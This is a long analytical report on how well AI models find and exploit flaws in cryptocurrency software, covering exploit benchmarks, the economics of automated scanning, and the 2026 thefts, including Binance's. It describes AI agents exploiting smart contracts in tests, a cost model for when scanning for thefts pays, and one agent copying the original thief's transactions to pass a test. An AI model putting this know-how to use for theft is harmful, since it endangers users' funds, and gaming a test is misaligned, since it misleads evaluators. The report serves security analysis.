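Hayes had reason to worry. Experts had checked Orchard for years before one engineer, using a day-old model, found a flaw that could have ruined the currency. Security Affairs finds it uncomfortable that nobody can know whether someone else found it first. Wilcox and colleagues say Hornby had AI tools that were available only to "white-hat" researchers, who look for flaws in order to fix them. They don't say whether Opus 4.8 was one of those tools, and such a head start may not last long.

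Mumtaz's argument also has merit. The flaw had existed since 2022, and AI didn't create it. Zcash was in more danger in April, when its users thought Orchard was safe, than in July, when the flaw was gone and a formally verified pool had opened. Shielded Labs was paying Hornby to look for such flaws when he found this one.

I'd put the two together by saying that the ability is dangerous and that this particular use of it went well.

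 The outcome depended on someone hiring a specialist before the model came out, and many smaller projects probably have nobody like Hornby.

One success also can't show how often such searches succeed, because runs in which a model finds nothing rarely make the news. But two other cases suggest that the Zcash discovery wasn't a fluke. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes an experiment that zkSecurity began in about March, before Hornby's discovery. zkSecurity ran its AI auditor on OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The auditor found a critical soundness flaw in one of OpenVM's code libraries and wrote a small demonstration of it. People still had to confirm the flaw and work out its consequences, but the AI's report was detailed enough that a very quick check convinced them to contact the developers.

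*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a slower approach by the security firm Trail of Bits. Before auditing a similar system called Miden, the firm had AI agents spend six months building tools to analyze its code. The tools exposed an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The work also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library were correct.

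Defenders found the flaws in all three cases, but this is little evidence of what attackers are doing, since thieves don't publish their methods. The Miden case is relevant to Ben-Sasson's remedy because Miden already uses STARKs, and its developers still left an input unchecked.

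## How well AI finds and exploits flaws in crypto software

Ben-Sasson's argument depends on AI getting better at attacking software. Since December 2025, several research groups have measured how well it attacks smart contracts. Scores have risen fast, but they vary so much between tests that different results could support very different conclusions.

Some of the confusion comes from news reports that treat three abilities as one. Finding a flaw means pointing to the mistake in the code. Exploiting it means writing a program that uses the mistake to take money, which can require many steps in the right order and amounts. Getting away with a theft is harder still, because the thief has to act on a live network before the contract's owners or a rival steps in, then spend the proceeds without getting caught. Hornby and Claude found the Orchard flaw and wrote an exploit for it, but had no reason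 to attempt a theft.

About 75 percent of 4,364 contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploitable, according to earlier research cited in *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Some of those reports were false alarms, and others described errors that posed no practical risk.

### Replaying old thefts

A blockchain keeps its whole history, so researchers can copy the ledger as it stood just before a theft and let an AI agent attack the copy. An agent is a model that can run programs, see the results and try again. The agent gets a smart contract and a time limit, and at the end a program checks whether the agent's balance has grown. The money is simulated, but researchers can work out its dollar value from real exchange rates, and few other kinds of software let them price a flaw so directly.

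Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method in a project for Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models exploited 207 of them, or 51 percent, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025) reported the results on December 2.

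The 51 percent comes from a generous way of counting. Each model had eight tries at each contract, and one success by any model was enough. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on one try in ten will succeed at least once in eight tries about 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^8). The gain is smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, since a thief can also try eight times, but the thief has to pay for all eight runs.

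The models may also have read about these thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 such contracts, for a simulated $3.7 million. All the models together exploited about 56 percent of the recent cases, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 18, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. The benchmark contains 117 serious flaws taken from 40 audits rather than from thefts. Most of the audits were open competitions in which reviewers look for bugs to win a reward. EVMbench scores finding, repairing and exploiting flaws separately. On exploiting, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 percent.

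Human auditors had labeled those flaws, sometimes incorrectly. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data in March and found at least four flaws labeled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

### Is it harder to find a flaw or to exploit one?

The best agent at EVMbench's launch found 45.6 percent of the flaws, but the exploit score was above 70 percent on a smaller set of them. OpenAI and its partners concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle, which would mean that a model able to find a flaw could usually exploit it too.

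Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of their models to have learned about them in training. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that produced a valid grade. Five agents then tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with up to six hours for each, and all 110 attempts failed.

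This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 exploited 65 percent of recent cases. I think most of the difference comes from how the tests were set up. SCONE-bench supplied the source code, useful background information and a starting balance of a million coins, and allowed eight tries. Peng and colleagues made the agents look up the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens they needed, which is closer to what a thief would face. Their study came partly from BlockSec, a security firm with an interest in the conclusion that AI can't replace human auditors, but they published their data and scripts for others to check.

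The investment firm a16z ran a smaller experiment in the spring of 2026. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested GPT-5.4 on 20 past cases of price manipulation, in which a thief briefly distorts a price that a contract relies on. The agent produced working exploits for 10 of them, but they then discovered that it had looked up the original thief's transactions and used them as a guide. Without access to later records, it produced working exploits for only 2 of the 20.

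Park and Gleason next wrote guidance based on the 20 original thefts, and the success rate rose to 70 percent. The agent correctly identified the flaw even in every failed case, but its instructions had made this easier by telling it which kind of flaw to look for. In some failures, the agent worked out the right approach but gave up because it wrongly calculated that the attack wouldn't be profitable. It succeeded more often after Park and Gleason lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100.

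Both conclusions may be right, but about different flaws. If a developer forgets to restrict who can use a powerful function, anyone who notices can usually exploit it with little further work. A flaw that allows price manipulation may be easy to see, but profiting from it takes a complicated series of trades.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) made a broader comparison using 541 past thefts. The top-scoring agent ran GPT-5.5, one of the best public models of the time, and correctly identified the flaw in 37.5 percent of cases. In the exploit test, the researchers told each agent the flaw's location and type, then measured what share of the original thief's profit it captured. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7 percent.

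By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model with restricted access, had done much better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reran SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported after January 1. Mythos Preview exploited every one and took a simulated $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. Twelve cases is a small sample, the model had eight tries at each, and Anthropic was testing its own product on a benchmark it had helped create. Still, the result suggests that the 110 failures reflect AI's abilities in early 2026 and the difficulty of one test, rather than a lasting limit on AI.

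Cheng and colleagues also report that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure, because a few large thefts dominate the totals. In the original study, two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the money from recent cases. A model that exploits one of these can double its revenue without being twice as capable. The trend also can't last. Zhang and colleagues put the funds in DeFi at more than $69 billion in 2026, and $35 million doubling every 0.7 months would pass that in under eight months.

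### Results from the second half of 2026

Once a model has exploited all 12 cases, it can improve its score only by taking more money from each. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a general problem, with frontier models becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks to measure.

Two smart-contract papers from the summer show how much an AI system's score depends on the task. In July, Zhang and colleagues reported a system that produced working exploits for 98 of 104 contracts in a standard collection, and for 9 of 11 real contracts with catalogued flaws. The system started with the type and location of each flaw, so those figures measure only how well it exploits known flaws. In August, *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three agents could identify the flaws in 387 contracts that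 thieves had exploited. The agents named the root cause in only 23.5 percent of cases. The rate fell to 6.6 percent when the researchers spread each program over several blockchain addresses, so that the agents first had to work out how the pieces fitted together.

The best evidence about newer frontier models comes from ordinary software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model sees the fix for each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. In results Cheng and colleagues published in May, Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code inside V8.

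OpenAI's models soon caught up. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete exploit on its own. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). In tests, the model also found two "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about. OpenAI responded by limiting the model to reviewing and repairing code.

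These results probably carry over partly to crypto. Xiao and colleagues argue that exploiting a smart contract takes much the same skills as exploiting other software, such as following a program's logic and checking what happens at its limits. Most smart contracts are also far smaller than a browser. But browser tests don't require an agent to judge whether a series of trades will make money, which is where GPT-5.4 went wrong.

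Another test covers whole attacks instead of single flaws. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported on December 1 that the model had completed every test on the hardest practice network run by AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, which imitates a well-defended company. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all the tests. This result may matter more to crypto than any smart-contract score, because the Bybit theft began on a developer's computer. An agent that can find its way through a company's network could reach money even if the smart contracts had none of the flaws in SCONE-bench.

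### What a simulated theft leaves out

Nobody defends a test copy of a blockchain, but on a real one, a contract's owners may notice strange activity and use an emergency stop. Other people can also watch the pool of waiting transactions, copy a profitable one and pay a higher fee to have theirs processed first. OpenAI notes that EVMbench can't test attacks that depend on precise timing, and that many widely used contracts have had much more scrutiny than those in its sample.

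The smart-contract tests also end when the agent has the money. It doesn't have to launder the funds, which means hiding where they came from so that an exchange will accept them. SCONE-bench excludes thefts that relied on tricking people or stealing private keys, and the CyberChainBench study contains almost no attacks that take more than one transaction. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an AI could carry out a large theft from start to finish.

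SCONE-bench gives its agents a million coins, which would be worth billions of dollars if the coins were ether. This is somewhat realistic, because real thieves borrow very large sums through "flash loans" from DeFi services. Anyone can take out these loans without collateral, as long as they repay them within the same transaction.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included the flaws. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 found the flaw in 36.3 percent of older cases but only 20.9 percent of those from 2025 onward, after its training data ended. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 percent. These results are consistent with the model partly remembering which contracts had which flaws but still having to write its own exploits. However, Peng and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 did better on new thefts than on EVMbench's older flaws. Memory can't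 explain that result, which probably reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

The tests can also make AI look weaker than it is. SCONE-bench stops an agent after 60 minutes and CyberChainBench after 30, but a thief could spend weeks building tools for one valuable target, as Hornby did for Zcash without intending to steal.

### When a search pays

Thieves don't need a high success rate if looking is cheap. A search pays when the chance of finding a flaw, multiplied by what the flaw is worth, exceeds the cost of looking:

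p × V > c

Here p is the chance that a scan of one contract finds an exploitable flaw, V is the average amount a thief could take, and c is the cost of the scan.

Xiao and colleagues published figures for all three. In October 2025, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts added to one network, Binance Smart Chain, over six months, and kept the 2,849 that issued a token, had recent trades and public source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476.

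The search cost an average of $1.22 per contract. It succeeded on 2 of 2,849 contracts, or about 1 in 1,425, and the average flaw was worth $1,847. That works out to a return of about $1.30 per contract, eight cents more than the cost, for a total profit of $218.

Even a small added expense would have erased this profit. A thief who paid 6 percent of the takings to launder them would have made nothing. Wages would have been a bigger expense. At a profit of eight cents a contract, paying for $10,000 of a programmer's time would have taken about 130,000 contracts, and only 2,849 had passed the filter. A thief would also have faced competition from other hackers. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw.

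A thief could also have made much more money. The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500 at the time of the test but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available in that token. Finding it then would have returned more than five times the cost of the search. With only two finds, p is very uncertain, and the true rate could easily be three times as high or a third as high.

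Benchmarks understate the cost of finding contracts to exploit. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million from 200 contracts at a cost of $2.39 each, or less than $500 in total. But the researchers already knew that someone had exploited a flaw in each of those contracts. A thief would also have to pay to scan contracts without flaws, which accounted for most of the spending in the search by Xiao and colleagues.

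Dividing c by p gives the average value a flaw must have for a search to break even. At October 2025 costs, that was $1,738. The figure halves to $869 if the cost per scan halves, if a better model finds twice as many flaws, or if a thief can rule out half the contracts in advance without excluding any with exploitable flaws.

Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. AI companies charge by the amount of text, so a thief could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money.

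Choosing a cheaper model can save even more. In CyberChainBench's exploit test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 percent at $4.45 per case, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 36.6 percent at $0.37. If the cost and success rate of searching ordinary contracts fell in the same proportions, the break-even value would drop from $1,738 to about $167. Running a downloaded model also lets a thief avoid relying on OpenAI, which can refuse to write exploits for its customers.

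The margin today is probably wider than eight cents, because a model that exploits more of the flaws it encounters should also find more in a search, unless developers have become much more careful. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview only on contracts with known flaws, so their results don't give a new value for p.

Cheaper searches would expose many small projects to theft. Xiao and colleagues left out 20,651 traded tokens with public code because each had less than $1,000 available on exchanges. None of these would be profitable to attack at a break-even value of $1,738, but some would be at $167. Their developers are among the least likely to have paid for an audit.

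## What the thefts of 2026 show about AI's part

If AI has made attacks easier, the "rapid rise in cyberattacks" that Ben-Sasson took for granted should show up in the number of thefts. Thieves took far more crypto in 2026 than in 2025, but most of the increase comes from one theft, and investigators have not established that AI helped with it.

### Losses by month

The security firm PeckShield counts "major hacks" and totals the amount stolen, without subtracting what victims recover. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026) gives PeckShield's figures for September and October, and CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) gives those for November.

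A rival firm, CertiK, also counts phishing, which means tricking people into handing over keys or approving payments. It publishes a second total that excludes money frozen or returned. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026) reports CertiK's October figures, and Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026) covers November. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives two quarterly estimates, and its *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) gives a third count for October.

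| Period | Count | Incidents | Losses before recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | Tally in EconoTimes | 222 | about $820 million |
| July–September | Same tally | 268 | $1.28 billion |
| July–September | Separate estimate in EconoTimes | 107 | $1.18 billion |
| September | PeckShield | – | $766 million |
| October | PeckShield | 56 | $6.48 billion |
| October | CertiK | about 96 | about $6.5 billion |
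| October | Third count in EconoTimes | 45 | $6.47 billion |
| November | PeckShield | 64 | $268.8 million |
| November | CertiK | 63 | $268.2 million |

The second-quarter loss and CertiK's number of incidents for October follow from percentage changes that the sources report.

The October totals agree because the same theft, from the exchange Binance, makes up nearly all of each. The incident counts differ much more. For the third quarter, one list has 268 incidents and the other 107, although their totals differ by only about $100 million. The longer list probably includes many small thefts that the shorter one leaves out.

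Totals for the year to the end of October differ for similar reasons. PeckShield counts $8.6 billion. CertiK, which includes phishing, counts $9.2 billion, about $2.7 billion of it from before October. CertiK's October figure falls from $6.5 billion to $3.47 billion after subtracting money frozen or returned, so headlines that use the gross figure can make the month's losses look nearly twice as large. The lower figure slightly understates the losses, though, because victims don't necessarily have the frozen money back.

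Estimates of the loss differ even for the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) lists $6.3 billion from Binance itself and two figures from analytics firms: $6.36 billion from TRM Labs and $5.91 billion, valued at the time of the theft, from Chainalysis. Chainalysis' own analysis, *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), has a higher figure in its title. Coin prices change by the hour, and the firms may not all count the same transfers.

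### How thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance

On October 29, thieves stole about four times as much from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, as Bybit had lost. According to Binance's November 3 account, as described in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer and others on the team.

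In September, the attackers contacted a software engineer about a job that didn't exist. At the second interview, they asked the engineer to download a test assignment, which contained malicious code that Binance's security software missed. Around October 20, the attackers began moving from the engineer's computer to two others, and by October 29 they had reached the tools that control the exchange's wallets.

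The attackers then used an internal signing service, which approves withdrawals, to approve their own. They first withdrew almost $400 million. Binance's staff were already investigating when the attackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and about 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. The staff lost time because they had to work out on the spot how to revoke the attackers' access.

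Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The thieves didn't need a key because they controlled a service that signed for them. The signatures were valid, as they had been at Bybit.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, called the accusation "absurd."

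Binance did much better than Bybit at stopping the stolen money, with about $2.85 billion frozen, or 45 percent of the loss. Much of the money was in stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can often block tokens at a particular address, which nobody can do with bitcoin. Binance promised to cover the rest of the loss from its own funds.

### Whether attacks are rising

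Whether losses rose or fell from October to November depends on which exceptional events are excluded. PeckShield's total fell by 96 percent, but only because October's figure included the Binance theft. Without that theft, October's losses were about $180 million, and November's were about 50 percent higher. But the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa accounts for about $133 million of November's losses, and if that is excluded too, November's losses were lower than October's.

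Comparing years gives better evidence of a rise. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, puts losses at $8.74 billion by early November, against $2.51 billion in 2025. Losses also rose steeply without the largest theft of each year (Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026), from roughly $1.0 billion in all of 2025 to roughly $2.4 billion in ten months of 2026. Still, by PeckShield's count, the ten largest thefts made up 92.3 percent of 2026 losses through October 31.

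The number of thefts is more informative about AI's part than their total value. If AI makes it easier to find security flaws, the small thefts that result would hardly change the total, because Binance accounts for most of it.

Between October and November, PeckShield's count of major hacks rose from 56 to 64, while CertiK's count of incidents fell from about 96 to 63. If thefts happen independently, a monthly count of about 60 will vary by around eight (√60) by chance, so PeckShield's increase could easily be noise. CertiK's fall is harder to attribute to chance, and it counts against Ben-Sasson's warning.

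Incidents rose by 46, from 222 in the second quarter to 268 in the third, which supports Ben-Sasson's warning. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22 between counts of that size, so the increase is probably real, though fuller reporting could explain some of it. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend or its cause.

Ben-Sasson may well have been thinking of the Binance theft, which happened no more than 13 days before he posted. The losses from the exchange Bitget and from two makes of hardware wallet, COLDCARD and Ledger, also came before his post, since all three are on PeckShield's list to October 31. The Arkéa theft probably did too, because the bank issued a statement about it on November 4. The attacks on Fluidkey on November 19 and Bullpen on November 24 came after his post. They only weakly support his prediction that attacks would not slow down, because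 more than 60 incidents were recorded that month and two more would have been likely even if he was wrong.

### How the other thieves got in

No published account of these thefts describes anyone computing a private key from a public one. Thieves took most of the money by exploiting people and their devices, one of the four places where security can fail. The thefts involving Binance, the trading platform Drift and Ledger were of this kind, and together they account for about 78 percent of PeckShield's total to the end of October. The Bitget theft probably was too. Bitget lost $387.5 million from its wallets while its private keys stayed safe, which suggests that the thieves found a way to get their withdrawals approved.

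The largest loss on the list caused by a plain programming error was at Liquid Network, a system for moving bitcoin. In September, thieves used a flaw in its software to take 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million. They returned $285 million after negotiations. Of the year's biggest thefts, this one is closest to what the laboratory tests measure.

CertiK attributes $21.5 million of November's losses to 34 exploits, $207.6 million to 11 "wallet compromises", and $22.1 million to six stolen private keys. Rivas calculates that the average wallet compromise cost nearly 30 times as much as the average exploit, and concludes that companies should look at how much money each signing system can move instead of judging their defenses by how many flaws they have fixed.

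Looking at signing systems is good advice, but one strange case accounts for much of the ratio. Arkéa's $133 million must be among the wallet compromises, because none of CertiK's other categories is large enough to contain it. Without Arkéa, the average wallet compromise cost about 12 times as much as the average exploit. Mercado Bitcoin, a Brazilian exchange that lost about $49 million, must also be among them if CertiK's figure is close to PeckShield's. The remaining nine cases would average about $2.8 million, still four or five times the average for exploits.

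It is doubtful whether Arkéa's loss counts as a crypto theft. The attackers got in through a service provider, according to CoinLab, and the bank described unauthorized transfers from its own account. The initial failure was in ordinary banking, and the thieves then used crypto to get away, exchanging the proceeds for ether and Monero, a currency designed to hide payments. The bank says customers' assets were unaffected and has not confirmed the amount stolen.

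The case also qualifies a comparison by Brian Peretti, a former technology chief at the US Treasury. In Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, he said he didn't know how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank, because banks at both ends of a payment run checks meant to stop suspicious transfers. He is probably right about $6 billion, but those checks evidently didn't protect Arkéa.

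The Ledger thefts are hard to classify for a different reason. A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps private keys away from an internet-connected computer, and in these cases somebody had added a hardware implant to the devices. Estimates of the loss start at $86 million, and PeckShield puts it at $93 million. The owners may have done everything right, and the thefts didn't require a flaw in the published software or the mathematics. The thefts still belong with people and devices, because the weakness was in the device the owner trusted.

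Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost about $12 million through a compromised key. Stealing a key is different from calculating it by breaking the cryptography. In October, the prediction market Predict.fun lost $397,708 from 29 users' wallets, and every withdrawal carried a signature made with the owner's real key. The security firm SlowMist lists the cause as "Private Key Leak," which doesn't explain how the attackers got the keys. Predict.fun traced the leak to another company's documentation website, which attackers had compromised.

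A day after the last of those withdrawals, an attacker took about $1 million from a lending pool called TranchePool. The pool's code had treated a scheduled repayment as already received, which let the attacker borrow the same amount twice. An AI agent could plausibly find a mistake like this, and if AI makes such searches easier, the effect should appear first in thefts of this size. SlowMist didn't record in its entry how the attacker found the mistake.

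### What evidence there is of AI

| Theft | Loss | Way in | Evidence that the thieves used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $6.3 billion | Engineer's computer, then the signing service | Experts' opinion |
| Bitget | $387.5 million | Withdrawals from its wallets, with keys intact | None reported |
| Liquid Network | $320 million | Software error | None reported |
| Drift | $292 million | Long deception with fake companies | Suggestion by TRM Labs |
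| KelpDAO | $285 million | Weeks of manipulation, according to TRM Labs | Suggestion by TRM Labs |
| Arkéa | $133 million | Service provider | None reported |
| Ledger devices | $86 million or more | Hardware implant | None reported |
| Chainflip | $12 million | Compromised key | None reported |

No investigator has publicly identified an AI model that the thieves used in any of these cases, or any step that a model carried out. This doesn't prove that AI played no part, since few investigators publish everything they find.

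The strongest claims concern North Korea, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the headlines suggest. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presents the use of AI as fact in its headline, but the article says that nobody has confirmed it. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the same mismatch, since its first sentence says only that AI "may be helping."

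The experts behind these stories think the hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive employees. They infer this mainly from how complex and precise the recent attacks were. TRM Labs made a similar argument in April, after the thefts from Drift and the DeFi service KelpDAO. It wrote that earlier North Korean thefts had often involved "simple private key compromises", whereas the new ones took weeks of manipulation. It suggested that AI might have helped, along with face-to-face meetings with the targets, which don't depend on AI.

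Complexity is weak evidence of AI use because these hackers could carry out complex attacks long before today's models existed. Sabin (2026) recalls in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* that they tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and got $81 million. Fake job interviews work well without a language model, and Greig notes that the methods Binance described resemble those in dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years.

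The other argument for AI's involvement is speed. Chainalysis found that the thieves emptied Binance's wallets in as little as 20 minutes. Eric Jardine, its head of research, told Sabin that no person could have approved so many transactions so quickly and that a computer must have done it. He is surely right, but an ordinary script can send thousands of payments without AI.

The laundering shows the same thing. The tracing firm Elliptic found that the thieves had used about 12,000 wallets for some 40,000 transactions, moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. A simple program could easily keep up that pace for the three and a half days or so it would take to go through 12,000 wallets. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made decisions. Of all the published statements about AI in this theft, that is the closest to an investigator's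 finding, and it weighs against AI's involvement, at least in the laundering.

TRM Labs also found that preparations began only 36 hours before the theft, which might suggest superhuman speed, but Binance traces the intrusion back to June. Both can be true if TRM Labs meant activity on the blockchains, such as setting up addresses to receive the money, and Binance meant the break-in to its own computers.

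### Why investigators can't easily tell

A blockchain records every payment but not how the sender decided to make it. Text is also weak evidence of AI use, because a persuasive job offer reads much the same whether a model or a person wrote it. Investigators could learn more from the attackers' own software, but Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng said they had used a "self-destruct mechanism" that erased tools and traces as they went.

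An AI company might recognize the attackers among its customers and publish their requests, which would be far better evidence than a judgment about style. But hackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no record of their requests with anyone else.

The experts quoted also tend to work for companies that sell protection against these attacks, and victims have an incentive to describe an attack as sophisticated. Their claims may still be true. Binance, however, has not said that the attackers used AI to plan or carry out the theft.

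Its account does give AI another role, as bait at one stage and a target at another. The malicious software in June was disguised as a way to install an AI coding tool, and Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. This role is better documented than any use of AI to carry out the theft, and it would be a danger even if models never got better at hacking. Companies have given their staff a new kind of software to install, often in a hurry, and attackers have taken advantage of it.

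### North Korea's use of AI

North Korean groups took most of the money stolen in 2026. TRM Labs attributes about 76 percent of hack losses in the first four months to them, and Chainalysis data reported by EconoTimes put their share for the year at 89 percent. Whether AI drove the year's losses therefore depends mostly on how much it helped North Korean hackers.

North Koreans' use of AI is clearer in job fraud, where they pose as applicants to get hired by foreign companies. Sabin reports that AI video and audio tools have let them greatly expand this fraud. According to Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice-security company Pindrop, North Koreans submitted 1 in 343 of the job applications its customers received last year and 1 in 47 this year. That is a sevenfold increase, though Pindrop may also have become better at spotting them.

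Someone who can pass as an applicant on a video call can probably also pass as a recruiter, which is how attackers got into Binance. Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts during 2026, many of them involving fake job offers or infected developer tools. AI would be most useful for making many such attempts, because each one takes less work and only one has to succeed. But Binance doesn't give a figure for earlier years, so outsiders can't check whether the number has risen.

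The concentration of losses counts against one version of Ben-Sasson's argument, that AI's main effect is to let unskilled people commit large thefts. If that were true, newcomers should be taking a growing share of the money, but Jardine sees the reverse, with North Korean hackers "crowding out other threat actors." AI may still be helping beginners with small thefts that barely affect the totals, or helping experts more than beginners.

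North Korea's hackers very likely use AI for something, as most programmers now do, but that does not show that AI caused the thefts. Showing that would require evidence that, without AI, the hackers could not have robbed Binance or would have tried less often. Nobody has published evidence of either.

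## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Developers can use the same AI models as thieves to find the same flaws. If developers look first, AI could leave crypto safer than before, as it did when Hornby found the Orchard flaw. The threat Ben-Sasson warned about would then mean a few difficult years rather than a lasting decline.

Attackers and defenders can use much the same models, so the models' skill alone doesn't determine who gains more. A thief and a developer have to do very different things with what a model finds.

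### The case for the attackers

Mitchell Amador of Immunefi, a company that runs bug-bounty programs, argued in June 2026 that AI gives attackers the advantage, as did the security chiefs of Anchorage and Solana in November. Chaliasos (2026) makes an economic case for this view in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, arguing that the cost of finding and exploiting bugs is collapsing and that most attackers adapt to this faster than most defenders.

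Developers have to find every serious flaw in a program, because a thief needs only one. Suppose a program has 20 such flaws and its developers have a 90 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Even if they had a 99 percent chance of finding each flaw, they would miss at least one in nearly a fifth of such programs.

A model's mistakes also cost defenders more than attackers. A developer has to pay someone to check each false alarm, while a thief whose model fails loses a little money and can try again.

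Complicated code used to have what Chaliasos calls "accidental shelter". Few people understood zero-knowledge systems well enough to attack them, and those people could usually find more money in a simpler contract. In 2026 hackers carried out the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Well-meaning hackers used one to rescue about $1.5 million, and somebody used the other to take 5 ETH. In both cases the developers had not properly finished the one-time set-up that these systems need. Chaliasos says AI detects this error immediately when given a very simple prompt, but auditors usually consider the set-up outside their job.

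Old contracts are especially exposed, because their code stays public and may be impossible to change, and they can still hold money after the team that looked after them has left. Aztec Connect, a service built on Ethereum, had already been retired when thieves robbed it twice within a few days in June, taking about $2.2 million each time. The two thefts exploited different errors, and the second was a missing rule in a circuit, much like Orchard's.

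Theft also pays immediately, while a researcher who reports a flaw has to wait for the project to confirm it. Bounty programs are filling up with duplicates and worthless AI-written reports. Chaliasos says it is becoming normal for projects to close their programs for this reason, which shuts out researchers who have found real flaws.

He cites as evidence PeckShield's monthly counts of hacks, which rose from 16 in January to about 40 a month from April to June and 50 in August. The count later reached 56 in October and 64 in November, quadrupling in ten months. That increase is far larger than chance would produce, and it is better evidence of a rise than a comparison of two quarters. August's losses were only about half of July's, so thieves seem to be attacking smaller targets more often. Cheaper attacks would have this effect, though the counts aren't enough to tell whether AI made them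 cheaper.

Chaliasos works for zkSecurity, which sells audits and an AI auditing tool, and Immunefi also makes money from security work. This commercial interest matters most for his claim that an audit from three years ago is now almost worthless. The bugs removed through an old audit are still gone, but the audit has lost most of its value as evidence that no others remain. That is a good reason to buy another audit, though it is a narrower claim than his.

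### Why the advantage might not last

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has made the best-known case for optimism. In his May essay *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) accepts that AI's skill at finding flaws is a severe problem but considers it temporary. In the post introducing the essay, reproduced by Bankless (2026), he wrote that many people had claimed AI would make secure code impossible, and added, "I have a much more optimistic take."

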